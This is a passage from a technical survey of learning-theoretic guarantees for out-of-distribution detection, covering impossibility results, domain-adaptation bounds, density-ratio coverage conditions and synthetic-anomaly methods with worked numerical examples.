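Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for classification in general. Their rules each use at most $k$ of $n$ features. With enough training examples, it is very likely that every rule that fits them perfectly also has a low error on new distributions. The new distribution must match the training distribution on the features that either this rule or the correct rule uses, but it may differ arbitrarily on all others. The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension of rules on $k$ known features, plus $k\log n$ for not knowing which features matter. For five out of 3,072 pixel values, the extra term is only about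 40. (For misses on outliers, the features of the correct rule drop out, because the correct label is always "flag".)

This guarantee depends on which rule training finds. Suppose that ID data have $x_1=x_2=0$, auxiliary outliers have $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, and test outliers have $x_1=x_2=1$. A detector that flags $x_1=1$ catches every outlier, but one that flags inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ fits the training data equally well and misses every test outlier. In this example, choosing the detector that uses fewer features gives the right one. Aaronson and colleagues use the same pair of rules to show why the features of the learned rule have to match.

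That preference does not help if the auxiliary outliers have $x_1=x_2=1$ and the test outliers have $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. A detector that flags $x_2=1$ uses only one feature and fits the training data, but it misses all test outliers. The feature $x_2$ could easily indicate traces of resizing.

Aaronson and colleagues also trained income predictors on census data from California and tested them in Texas. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% with about 100 features and fell to 77.3% with about 700, while accuracy on held-out Californian data hardly changed. A developer who chose the model with the highest held-out accuracy in California would have used about 450 features and reached 86.2% in Texas, avoiding most of the loss. This was ordinary classification without outliers, but it shows that irrelevant features can lower accuracy on a new distribution while hardly affecting it on the training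 distribution.

### When no better bound exists

If a detector accepts some region outside the ID support and all test outliers lie in that region, the detector misses every one of them. The ID data and the auxiliary outliers don't depend on where the test outliers lie, so neither do the false-alarm rate, the auxiliary miss rate or anything else the developer can measure. A bound on the test miss rate that uses only these quantities and holds for every $P_O$ must therefore be at least 100%.

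To escape this argument, a detector would have to reject everything outside the ID support. No one can be sure of building such a detector from a finite sample, because a gap between ID examples may contain outliers or ID data that the sample missed. For example, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a region that holds 1% of the ID data. Flagging every gap would catch every outlier, but it would also flag nearly all new ID images, because new photographs are almost never identical to training photographs.

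### Small divergence and small joint error

Domain adaptation has a similar limit, even though its learners can get more information than in outlier exposure. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) give the learner labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They assume covariate shift, meaning that an input has the same correct label in both distributions. They show that adding either a small H-delta-H divergence or a small $\lambda$, the combined error of the best single rule, is not enough to guarantee success. In both cases, for any learner, however large its samples are, some pair of distributions and some labelling lead to an error of at least 50% with probability at least 50%.

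To cover the case where the divergence is small but $\lambda$ is not, the proof interleaves the two distributions. Let the source consist of the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999, all labelled "flag", and the target of the even numbers from 2 to 2,000. The class consists of all thresholds, so any two of its rules disagree on an interval. The shares of the source and target that fall in any interval differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the divergence is small. The correct label for all the even numbers could be "flag" or "accept", and the learner sees the same data either way. Any rule's target error rates under the two labellings add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. If the correct label is "accept", $\lambda$ is close to 1, and the usual bound accounts for the failure through this term.

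This danger doesn't affect misses in outlier exposure, because the correct label of every test outlier is "flag". It returns if a developer tries to shrink the divergence by training features that make the training and deployed mixtures of ID data and outliers look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al.) proves that this involves a trade-off when the label shares differ. If the mixtures look identical, every detector using those features flags the same share of both. When outliers make up 50% of the training mixture and 1% of the deployed one, the detector's error rates on the two mixtures then add up to at least 49%.

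A small $\lambda$ without a small divergence fails for a different reason. Suppose the source is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its correct label is "flag" from 0.85 to 0.95 and "accept" elsewhere. The target lies between 0.95 and 1. Each rule accepts everything below a threshold and flags the rest. If the target's correct label is "accept", a threshold of 1 makes no errors on the target and is wrong on 10% of the source. If it is "flag", a threshold of 0.85 makes no errors on the target and is wrong on 5% of the source. So $\lambda$ is at most 10% either way, but the learner can't tell which threshold to use, and training may not find a good detector even though one exists. Here too, the proof interleaves source and target points, this time between 0.95 and 1, so that both labellings satisfy covariate shift.

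The same example shows that reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target, can increase the target error. Ordinary training chooses the threshold 0.85, while reweighting emphasises the "accept" labels above 0.95 and chooses 1. Reweighting therefore lowers the target error from 100% to 0% if the target's label is "accept", but raises it from 0% to 100% if the label is "flag".

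Even when stronger assumptions make learning possible, it can remain impractical. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the required sample size can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related. There are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR-sized images with 256 levels per pixel value.

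### Learning without any outliers

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, studies learners that see only ID data. It defines detection as learnable for a family of pairs of ID and outlier distributions if one algorithm approaches the lowest possible error for every pair, at a rate that doesn't depend on the pair. If the family contains all possible pairs, detection is not learnable for any class with more than one detector.

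The proof relies on the share of outliers being unknown. The learner sees no outliers, so it has to choose the same detector whatever their share will be. That detector must have almost no unnecessary false alarms, in case outliers are rare, and almost no unnecessary misses, in case they are common. If ID data and outliers overlap, no detector can meet both requirements. For example, with ID data from $N(0,1)$ and outliers from $N(2.5,1)$, the best threshold is 1.25 when half of the inputs are outliers and 3.09 when 1% are.

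A developer can avoid this conflict by fixing the false-alarm rate. But Fang and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of outliers. The remaining difficulty is where the outliers lie. A score that falls as $x$ rises has an AUROC of 96%, the best possible, against outliers from $N(2.5,1)$, but 4% against outliers from $N(-2.5,1)$.

Detection can be unlearnable even when the supports are disjoint. Fang and colleagues show that this happens if the class of detectors has finite VC dimension, includes, for each input, a detector that flags it, and has no cap on how many inputs a detector may accept. For fully connected networks of a suitable size, disjoint supports suffice only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are $10^{7398}$ possible images, so we can infer little from this about any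 realistic sample.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a weaker, non-uniform definition of learnability. The number of ID examples may depend on the unknown distributions, as long as the learner eventually stops with a good detector. The learner may also know the share of outliers, $\alpha$. Disjoint supports are still not enough, because no learner has an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on every pair of ID and outlier distributions with disjoint supports. This bound is 25% when half of the inputs are outliers.

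A small hypothesis class does not guarantee that outlier detection is learnable. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that detection is learnable whenever the class is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning and always contains a perfect detector. Garov and Chaudhuri refute this with a class of detectors that each accept the whole interval from 0 to 1 except one point. The class has a VC dimension of only 1, but a learner can't tell from a finite ID sample which point to leave out.

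### Separation and smoothness

Detection becomes learnable if outliers keep a known minimum distance $\tau$ from the ID support. Garov and Chaudhuri's detector accepts every input within $\tau$ of some ID training example and flags the rest. It never misses an outlier, so its only errors are false alarms, which become rarer as the training examples fill the ID support.

The number of examples can be enormous. Divide the ID support into $N$ cells in which no two points are more than $\tau$ apart. One training example in a cell is enough to make the detector accept the whole cell. If cell $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the ID data, the expected false-alarm rate after $n$ examples is at most

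$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)^n\;\le\;\frac{N}{e\,n}.$$

For ID data between 0 and 1 with $\tau=0.1$, ten cells suffice, and 74 examples bring this bound below 5%. For a nine-dimensional unit cube with $\tau=0.5$, the same calculation gives about 10 million cells and 74 million examples. Fewer suffice if the data fill only a thin part of the cube. If the size of the ID support is not limited, no fixed number of examples is enough for all distributions, so learning is only non-uniform, meaning that the number required depends on the distribution.

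Assuming a smooth density can replace assuming a minimum distance. Garov and Chaudhuri assume that the density of either the ID data or the outliers is Hölder continuous, meaning it changes by at most $C\,|x-x'|^{\gamma}$ between any two points $x$ and $x'$, with known $C$ and $\gamma$. If the supports are disjoint and the outlier density is smooth, outliers must be sparse near ID data. Suppose $C=\gamma=1$, ID data lie between 0 and 1, and the detector accepts everything within 0.05 of a training example. The accepted region then has length at most 1.1 and outlier density at most 0.05, so the miss rate is at most 5.5%. If the ID density is smooth instead, the learner estimates that density and accepts only regions where it is high enough.

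Some plausible geometric assumptions are too weak, such as assuming that the ID support is convex and disjoint from the outliers. A detector can then safely accept the convex hull of the training examples, but almost all ID data could lie on the edge of a disc, where the hull of a finite sample covers almost none of them. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no other method solves this problem in two or more dimensions. Requiring the ID data to have a density removes the problem, though only in the non-uniform sense.

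### What auxiliary outliers change

Both learnability papers exclude auxiliary outliers. Their positive results carry over to outlier exposure, because a learner can ignore the additional data. Their impossibility results also carry over if the auxiliary outliers come from one fixed distribution $P_A$ that does not depend on the ID data or the test outliers. If a method of outlier exposure succeeded on every pair of ID and test-outlier distributions in a family, a learner without auxiliary outliers could succeed too, by drawing its own examples from $P_A$ and running the same method. A result that rules out such a learner therefore also rules out the method.

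This argument fails if auxiliary outliers provide information about the other two distributions, as good ones do. They mark regions where the detector should accept nothing, and they let the developer measure misses there. The impossibility then applies only to test outliers outside those regions, which make up the uncovered mass in the diversity bound. Removing that term requires a further assumption.

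### Three ways to get a useful bound

One option is to restrict the class of detectors, for example to two-sided thresholds or rules with few features. The restriction has to exclude the misleading cues, and using a small network may not do this, since a small network can still tell image collections apart. Restricting the class can also increase the number of missed outliers. The two-sided detector missed more of the outliers from $N(2.5,1)$ than the one-sided detector did. Assumptions about the test outliers are still necessary, because the two-sided detector accepts every outlier at 1.

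Developers can also accept a weaker guarantee than uniform success. If they know the minimum distance, they could collect ID data until the false-alarm rate on fresh examples is low enough, without knowing in advance how long this will take. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such weaker guarantees may partly explain why detectors work in practice. They also suspect that benchmarks contain "average-case" data, for which worst-case theorems are too pessimistic. A guarantee for average cases would still need an assumption about how test outliers arise.

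The remaining option is to restrict the test outliers. Minimum-distance and smoothness assumptions restrict them relative to the ID data, without using the auxiliary set. A coverage assumption restricts them relative to the auxiliary outliers, which is closer to the idea behind outlier exposure. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that penalising the distance between densities is often wasteful, and proposes a bound based on how much of the target's support the source covers. Suppose that 90% of auxiliary outliers are textures and 10% are scenes, and that these shares are reversed among test outliers. The total variation is at least 0.8, but if each category has the same distribution in both sets, the uncovered mass is 0. A detector that misses 1% of textures and 1% of scenes during training then also misses 1% of the test outliers.

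## Coverage as a limit on the density ratio

In the example of textures and scenes, suppose a detector misses 1% of the auxiliary outliers. In the worst case, these are all scenes, so the detector misses a tenth of all scenes and therefore 9% of the test outliers. The discrepancy bound for a rich class is at least 81%, because it adds a total variation of at least 0.8 to the auxiliary miss rate. The 9% limit instead multiplies the auxiliary miss rate by nine, because scenes make up 90% of the test outliers and 10% of the auxiliary outliers.

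The density ratio extends this factor to single inputs:

$$r(x)=\frac{p_O(x)}{p_A(x)} .$$

A coverage condition limits this ratio, and the stricter the limit, the more a low auxiliary miss rate says about test outliers.

### Support inclusion gives no rate

The weakest condition is that auxiliary outliers occur wherever test outliers do, so that $p_A(x)>0$ whenever $p_O(x)>0$. A detector with auxiliary miss rate $M_A=0$ then has test miss rate $M_O=0$. For any fixed such pair of distributions, $M_O$ approaches zero as $M_A$ does, but it may do so very slowly.

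Suppose test outliers fall into categories with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while the same categories have shares of 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 in the auxiliary set, each the square of the one before. The rest of the auxiliary set consists of outliers that never appear in deployment. A detector that misses only the fourth category misses one in 65,536 auxiliary outliers and one in 16 test outliers. If it misses only the fifth, the rates are one in 4.3 billion and one in 32. Halving the test miss rate therefore requires squaring the auxiliary miss rate, and other choices of shares can require an even larger reduction.

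Finite samples add a further problem, because a training set may contain no examples at all of a rare category.

### A bounded ratio

Now suppose that $r(x)\le C$ everywhere. The proof of the bound is one line:

$$M_O(h)=\int_{h\text{ accepts}} r(x)\,p_A(x)\,dx\;\le\; C\int_{h\text{ accepts}}p_A(x)\,dx = C\,M_A(h).$$

The bound does not depend on a hypothesis class, so it holds for a network of any size. The density ratio matters only where the detector accepts inputs. For example, the transport ball approach failed for test outliers from $N(8,1)$, although the running detector, which flags $x>1.645$, catches nearly all of them. Their density ratio to the auxiliary outliers $N(4,1)$ grows without bound as $x$ increases, but the detector flags all of those large values. In the accepted region, the ratio is below one in ten million.

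For the usual test outliers $N(2.5,1)$, the density ratio is $e^{4.875-1.5x}$. It grows without limit as $x$ decreases, on the side that the detector accepts, so no finite $C$ bounds it.

### Letting some outliers exceed the limit

The remedy is to split the accepted region. Where the ratio is at most $C$, the argument above applies. Where it is larger, assume that the detector misses everything:

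$$M_O(h)\;\le\;C\,M_A(h)+P_O\big(r(x)>C\big).$$

The last term is the uncovered mass, which now also includes test outliers in regions where auxiliary outliers are present but too rare. Even an infinite ratio adds little to the bound if few test outliers fall where it occurs. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a small example in which training data are uniform on the numbers 1 to $n$ and test data are uniform on 1 to $n+1$, so the ratio is infinite at $n+1$. If we treat the training data as auxiliary outliers and the test data as test outliers, then with $n=99$ the test miss rate is at most 0.99 times the auxiliary miss rate plus 1%.

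In the running example, the ratio exceeds 20 for $x$ below 1.25, where 10.6% of test outliers lie. With an auxiliary miss rate of 0.93%, the bound is 18.5% plus 10.6%, or 29%. The true miss rate is 19.6%, and the discrepancy bound was 56%.

The split wastes something, because it ignores the auxiliary outliers that do occur in the sparse region. Keeping them gives

$$M_O(h)-C\,M_A(h)\;\le\;\int\max\{p_O-C\,p_A,\,0\}\,dx=P_O(r>C)-C\,P_A(r>C),$$

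a quantity known as the hockey-stick divergence. At $C=1$ it is the total variation, so the earlier discrepancy bound for the class of all detectors is the special case in which nobody multiplies.

| $C$ | $C$ times auxiliary miss rate | Test outliers with ratio above $C$ | Simple bound | Hockey-stick bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 77.3% | 78% | 56% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 37.3% | 42% | 25% |
| 11.1 | 10.3% | 19.6% | 30% | 19.6% |
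| 20 | 18.5% | 10.6% | 29% | 23% |
| 100 | 92.6% | 1.0% | 94% | 93% |

The hockey-stick bound is exact at $C=11.1$ because the detector accepts precisely the inputs whose density ratio exceeds 11.1. A developer could not pick that value without knowing the test outliers, but could defend a claim such as "at most a tenth of the outliers will be of kinds that are more than 20 times as common as in our collection".

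Multiplication also magnifies sampling error. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality allowed 1.5 percentage points of error for 10,000 auxiliary outliers. Multiplying this by 20 gives 30 points, which raises the bound to 59% and removes its advantage over the discrepancy bound. A developer can get a tighter bound by fixing the threshold on ID data and putting a binomial confidence limit on the miss rate at that threshold. With 93 misses among 10,000 held-out auxiliary outliers, the 97.5% upper confidence limit is about 1.1%, which gives a bound of about 33%.

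If developers have unlabelled test outliers, they can try to estimate the ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that most of the literature assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly. That paper handles unbounded ratios by estimating a relative ratio, truncating it, and converting it back. The truncation limits the estimated ratio, as $C$ limits the true ratio here. Such estimates are usually used to reweight the training data, but *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) points out that reweighting may be redundant when the ratio is bounded. The bound $C\,M_A$ suggests that this is because a detector that misses almost no auxiliary outliers will miss few test outliers with or without weights.

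### Averaging the ratio

Another way to tolerate large values is to limit an average of the ratio instead of its maximum. For $q>1$, let

$$\beta_q=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_A}\,r(x)^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

If the auxiliary support contains the test support, the miss rate is the average of $r(x)$ times an indicator of acceptance, and Hölder's inequality separates the two factors:

$$M_O(h)=\mathbb{E}_{P_A}\big[r(x)\,\mathbf 1[h\text{ accepts }x]\big]\;\le\;\beta_q\,M_A(h)^{1-1/q}.$$

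The Rényi divergence $D_q$ is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. When $D_q$ is measured in bits, $\beta_q=2^{\frac{q-1}{q}D_q}$. As $q$ grows, $\beta_q$ approaches the maximum ratio and the exponent approaches 1, which recovers $C\,M_A$.

For two bell curves of equal width whose means differ by $\Delta$ standard deviations, $\beta_q=e^{(q-1)\Delta^2/2}$. In the running example $\Delta=1.5$, so $\beta_2=3.08$. The bound is $3.08\times\sqrt{0.0093}$, or about 30%, and no other $q$ gives a noticeably lower bound. So a finite second moment gives nearly the same result as the split at $C=20$. Because the bound scales with the square root of the auxiliary miss rate, lowering it to 10% requires that rate to fall about ninefold, from 0.93% to 0.1%.

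### Weight ratios in domain adaptation

Ben-David and Urner express the same idea with the inverse ratio. Their weight ratio is the smallest value of $S(b)/T(b)$ over a collection of sets $b$, where $S$ is the source distribution and $T$ the target. If the sets are single points, it is one over the largest density ratio. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the corresponding bound, that target error is at most source error divided by the weight ratio.

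Ben-David notes that the bound can become meaningless if the source error can't be made small. The running example has this problem, because cutting auxiliary misses to 0.1% means lowering the threshold to 0.91, where the detector would flag 18% of ID data. Ben-David also notes that a limit on the ratio at every point is a strong assumption, and that learning the ratio may take unrealistically many target examples.

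Adaptation can be hard even when the weight ratio is high. Ben-David and Urner consider problems on a finite set of inputs $X$ where the weight ratio is at least 1/2 and a class of VC dimension 1 contains a perfect rule for the target. No algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with failure probability $\delta$ on all such problems if it has fewer than $\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|X|}$ source and target examples in total. For CIFAR-sized images with $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, this bound is about $10^{3699}$ examples.

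This is consistent with the simple bound. The class fits the target perfectly, but nothing ensures that a learner can reach a low error on the source. If it could, the target error would be at most twice the source error. In outlier exposure, a developer can check whether the source error is low by measuring the miss rate on held-out auxiliary outliers.

Requiring a positive weight ratio is a weaker assumption when the ratio is measured only on larger sets. The interleaved odd and even numbers from the impossibility proof have a pointwise weight ratio of 0, but on intervals of a hundred numbers or more it is about 1. The learner must then generalise from points to their neighbours, which requires that labels rarely change over short distances. Under such an assumption, Ben-David gives a guarantee for labelling each target input like its nearest source example in the $d$-dimensional unit cube.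 The guarantee's sampling term is proportional to $m^{-1/(d+1)}$ divided by the weight ratio, where $m$ is the number of source examples. If the weight ratio halves, keeping this term the same takes $2^{d+1}$ times as many examples, or 2,048 times as many in ten dimensions.

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, combine the averaged ratio with a separate term for uncovered inputs. Their subject is a weighted collection of classifiers, called voters. The Gibbs risk is the error rate of a voter drawn at random for each input, and it satisfies

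$$\text{target risk}\;\le\;\tfrac12\,d_T+\beta_q\,e_S^{\,1-1/q}+\eta .$$

Here $d_T$ is the probability that two random voters disagree on a target input, $e_S$ is the probability that both are wrong on a source input, and $\eta$ is the share of the target outside the source support, multiplied by the worst error of any voter there. Germain and colleagues assume that $\eta$ is small. For a single detector judged only on outliers, $d_T$ is zero and $e_S$ is the auxiliary miss rate, so the formula becomes the Hölder bound plus the uncovered mass.

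With several detectors, the density ratio multiplies the rate at which two detectors are both wrong, which is smaller than the error rate of a single detector. Suppose that each member of a large ensemble misses 10% of auxiliary outliers and that the misses are independent. Two random members then both miss an auxiliary outlier 1% of the time, so with $C=20$ the middle term is 20%, compared with 200% for a single detector. If the members disagree on 18% of test outliers, as they do on auxiliary ones, the bound is 29%. Measuring that disagreement requires no labels, but it does require test outliers, or at least deployment data that contains them.

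### Coverage by a reference distribution

One way to limit the density ratio is to generate the auxiliary outliers from a known distribution that is spread over the whole input space.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, assume that anomalies are not concentrated. They fix a reference distribution $\mu$, often uniform, and let $h(x)$ be the density of the ID data relative to $\mu$. An input counts as anomalous if $h(x)\le\rho$ for a chosen level $\rho$.

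Finding this region is an ordinary classification problem. Give the ID data a total weight of $1/(1+\rho)$ and artificial samples from $\mu$ a weight of $\rho/(1+\rho)$. At any point the two classes then have weights in the proportion $h(x)$ to $\rho$, so the best classifier accepts exactly where $h(x)>\rho$. Steinwart and colleagues prove that a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest possible classification error if and only if its accepted regions approach the correct one. They also prove that a suitably tuned support vector machine, a classifier that seeks a wide margin between classes, gets there for every ID distribution that has a density relative to $\mu$. That theorem promises convergence without a rate. (Their earlier conference paper, *Density Level Detection is Classification* (2004), also includes learning rates.)

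The share of $\mu$ in the accepted region, called the region's volume, is the miss rate on auxiliary outliers. It also limits the miss rate $M_O$ on unseen test outliers. If their density relative to $\mu$ is at most $K$, then $M_O\le K\times\text{volume}$. For example, suppose the ID data come from $N(0,1)$, the detector accepts $|x|\le1.96$, and $\mu$ is uniform from −20 to 20. The volume is then 9.8%. Test outliers spread evenly over any ten units of that range have $K=4$, so the detector misses at most 39.2% of them.

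For the concentrated outliers $N(2.5,1)$, however, $K$ is 16 and the bound is 156%. A better proof wouldn't help much, because the same limit on density also permits outliers from $N(0,1)$, which have the same distribution as the ID data. No guarantee based on that limit can therefore be below 95%, so a useful guarantee depends on the premise that anomalies are spread out.

Steinwart and colleagues note that if $\mu$ and $\rho$ define what an anomaly is, the definition cannot be wrong. But if anomalies such as real intrusions exist independently of that definition, a wrong guess about $\mu$ causes what they call model error. A detector can then solve the artificial problem almost perfectly while doing poorly on the real one.

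Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, mix uniform synthetic anomalies with a set of known ones. If a share $\tilde s$ of the training anomalies is known, with density $h_-$, the mixture has density

$$h_2(x)=\tilde s\,h_-(x)+(1-\tilde s)\;\ge\;1-\tilde s .$$

The density ratio is then at most $K/(1-\tilde s)$ everywhere. In the running example, using an even mix of $N(4,1)$ and uniform outliers from −20 to 20 lowers the largest ratio from infinity to 11.4. The detector that accepts $|x|\le1.96$ misses 5.9% of this mix, so the bound on its miss rate for test outliers is 68%, while the true rate is 29.5%. The bound is loose, but it no longer needs a term for uncovered outliers.

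Lau and colleagues motivate the method with patients whose known illness involves high blood pressure. A classifier trained on them alone treats very low blood pressure as normal, which is the one-sided detector's mistake. Their convergence theorem concerns the function $f_P(x)$, the probability that $x$ is normal minus the probability that it is anomalous. It assumes that

- the data lie in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$, with a known reference distribution;
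- $f_P$ is Hölder continuous with exponent $\alpha$;
- inputs with $|f_P(x)|\le t$ have a total probability of at most a constant times $t^q$, which keeps ambiguous inputs rare (this $q$ is unrelated to the one in $\beta_q$).

For networks of a prescribed size, the error above the best possible is then of order

$$\Big(\frac{(\log n)^4}{n}\Big)^{\frac{\alpha(q+1)}{d+\alpha(q+2)}},$$

where $n$ is the smallest of the three sample sizes (normal data, known anomalies and synthetic anomalies). Up to the logarithm, no method can improve on this rate in general. With $\alpha=q=1$ and ten dimensions, the exponent is 2/13, so halving the excess error takes about 90 times as much data.

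The theorem describes error on the training mixture. An unseen kind of anomaly affects the bound only through the density ratio. If normal and anomalous data overlap, that ratio also multiplies the error that remains at the optimum.

In experiments on five datasets, adding synthetic anomalies improved a plain classifier on 19 of 24 unseen anomaly categories. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, for which random guessing scores the share of anomalies in the test data. On network traffic, with privilege escalation as the known attack, the results were:

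| Attack | Random guessing | Known anomalies only | With synthetic anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (unseen) | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.793 |
| Probing (unseen) | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.649 |
| Remote access (unseen) | 0.218 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| Privilege escalation (known) | 0.007 | 0.609 | 0.486 |

Without synthetic anomalies, the classifier did worse than random guessing on two of the three unseen attacks. Adding them improved performance on unseen attacks but reduced it somewhat on the known one, and this reduction grew with the number of synthetic anomalies. At 20 synthetic anomalies per real training example, the score on privilege escalation fell to 0.298.

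### The cost in high dimension

Uniform coverage becomes expensive quickly. Suppose auxiliary outliers fill the cube $[0,1]^d$ evenly and test outliers fill a smaller cube inside it with half the side length. The smaller cube has a volume of $2^{-d}$, so the density ratio there is

$$C=2^d .$$

$C$ is 1,024 for $d=10$ and about $10^{925}$ for a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values. If one cube's side is 90% as long as the other's, $C$ falls to 2.9 in ten dimensions but is still about $10^{141}$ in 3,072.

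The bound is attained by a detector that accepts the smaller cube and flags everything else. In ten dimensions, this detector misses one in 1,024 auxiliary outliers and every test outlier. Ruling out such a failure takes many auxiliary outliers. If a detector catches all $m$ held-out auxiliary outliers, its miss rate on auxiliary outliers is below $3/m$ with 95% confidence, so guaranteeing at most 10% test misses requires about $30\,C$ of them, or 31,000 for $d=10$. Steinwart and colleagues ran their synthetic experiments in ten dimensions with 2,000 reference samples for training, of which about two would fall in any given cube of half the side length.

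Gaussian distributions have the same problem, because many small shifts add up. If 3,072 independent Gaussian values each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, $\beta_2$ is about 4.7 million, and the Rényi bound stays above 10% until the auxiliary miss rate falls below one in $10^{15}$.

Real photographs occupy a tiny part of pixel space, so a collection of real images can cover other real images far better than uniform noise does, but it may still not cover them well enough. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* states that the source typically does not cover the target in modern high-dimensional problems, and that methods based on density ratios are inapplicable in that case.

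### Coverage in a feature space

The usual reply is that a network doesn't decide on pixels. It computes features $g(x)$ and accepts or flags on that basis, so coverage only has to hold for the features. The reply is correct as far as it goes. The proof of $M_O\le C\,M_A$ works unchanged with the feature densities, and their ratio is

$$r_g(z)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_A}\big[r(x)\,\big|\,g(x)=z\big],$$

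an average of pixel-space ratios, which can't exceed their maximum. If auxiliary and test outliers differ only in the colour of one pixel and $g$ ignores that pixel, the ratio drops from infinity to 1.

The number of features still matters. Lau and colleagues ran their image tests on 1,024 features from DINOv2. In a cube of that dimension, halving the side gives a ratio of about $10^{308}$, and with $\alpha=q=1$ their rate would require about $10^{155}$ times as much data to halve the excess error. The theorem can't explain why synthetic anomalies helped most consistently on these images, the dataset with the most dimensions and the fewest training examples. The features may vary in far fewer than 1,024 directions, which would make the relevant $d$ much smaller, but that is an additional assumption about both groups of outliers.

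Training the features on the auxiliary outliers pushes those outliers out of the accepted region of feature space, where the bound requires them to be common. Since $C\ge M_O/M_A$ in any feature space the detector uses, observed miss rates give a lower limit on the ratio's maximum. In Wan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, plain outlier exposure missed 0.21% of the Tiny ImageNet outliers, which resemble the auxiliary ones, and 61.26% of the CIFAR-10 images. If the auxiliary miss rate is also 0.21%, the ratio for CIFAR-10 reaches at least 290 somewhere in the accepted region. The split bound with $C=20$ then implies that at least 57% of the CIFAR-10 images lie where the ratio exceeds 20.

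Features can also discard the information that distinguishes outliers from ID data. Suppose ID data have $x_1=x_2=0$, auxiliary outliers have $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, and test outliers have $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$. Keeping only $x_1$ allows perfect training performance, but it maps every test outlier onto the ID data, where there are no auxiliary outliers. Coverage in feature space therefore requires that the features keep test outliers apart from ID data and that auxiliary outliers fall where test outliers do. Germain and colleagues suggest learning a representation that shrinks the uncovered part of the target, but their method would project both source and target examples into the new space, and outlier exposure has no target examples.

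## Coverage of the border around in-distribution data

Density-ratio bounds require auxiliary outliers wherever a detector might accept test outliers. A less demanding approach is to place auxiliary outliers only near the ID data, assuming that a detector that rejects them will also reject anything farther out. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) contains an early version of this approach. In its two-dimensional example, a classifier trained on outliers from a large box was still overconfident close to the ID data. The paper proposed generating outliers near the ID data instead, in the hope that their effect would spread to the whole outlier region.

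### Two premises

The plan depends on two premises:

- the auxiliary outliers surround the ID data on all sides;
- if a detector flags a point on this border, it also flags every point farther out in the same direction.

Together they give a bound. Suppose the auxiliary outliers lie on a sphere around the centre of the ID data. For a test outlier $x$ outside the sphere, let $b(x)$ be the point where the line from the centre to $x$ crosses the sphere. By the second premise, a detector that accepts $x$ also accepts $b(x)$, so

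$$M_O(h)\;\le\;P_O(\text{inside the sphere})+C_b\,M_A(h),$$

where $C_b$ is the largest density ratio between the border points $b(x)$ and the auxiliary outliers. Only the direction of a test outlier matters now, not its distance. With ID data from $N(0,1)$, half of the auxiliary outliers could sit at −4 and half at 4. If all test outliers lie near 100, their border point is always 4 and $C_b$ is 2, although the ordinary density ratio is infinite.

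The first premise is still hard to satisfy in high dimensions, because ignoring distance removes only one dimension. Placing an auxiliary outlier within 30 degrees of every direction takes at least $2^d$ outliers in $d$ dimensions, the same growth as covering a cube uniformly. A learner can succeed with fewer only if its detectors have a simple shape.

### A theorem for spherical detectors

In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee for detectors that accept everything inside a ball and flag everything outside it. Any such ball that contains the centre of the ID data satisfies the second premise.

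The ID data follow $N(\mu,\sigma^2I)$ in $d$ dimensions, so for large $d$ most of them lie at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from $\mu$. An attacker may change each value of an outlier by up to $\epsilon$. The test outliers can follow any distribution that puts at most a small share $\epsilon_\tau$ within distance

$$\tau=\sigma\sqrt d+\sigma\gamma+\epsilon\sqrt d$$

of $\mu$, where $\gamma$, between 0 and $\sqrt d$, sets the margin. The ball around $\mu$ with radius $\sigma\sqrt d+\sigma\gamma$ has a false-alarm rate of at most $e^{-c\gamma^2}$ for some constant $c$. Its miss rate is at most $\epsilon_\tau$ even under attack, since the attacker can move an outlier by at most $\epsilon\sqrt d$.

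The learner has to estimate $\mu$. Without outliers, it can use the mean of $n$ ID examples, which is typically off by about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. This error must be small compared with $\sigma\gamma$, which takes about $d/\gamma^2$ examples. With a further term for estimating the radius, the same two guarantees hold with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if

$$n\ge C\Big(\frac{d}{\gamma^2}+\frac{d}{\gamma^4}\Big)\log\frac1\alpha$$

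for a large enough constant $C$.

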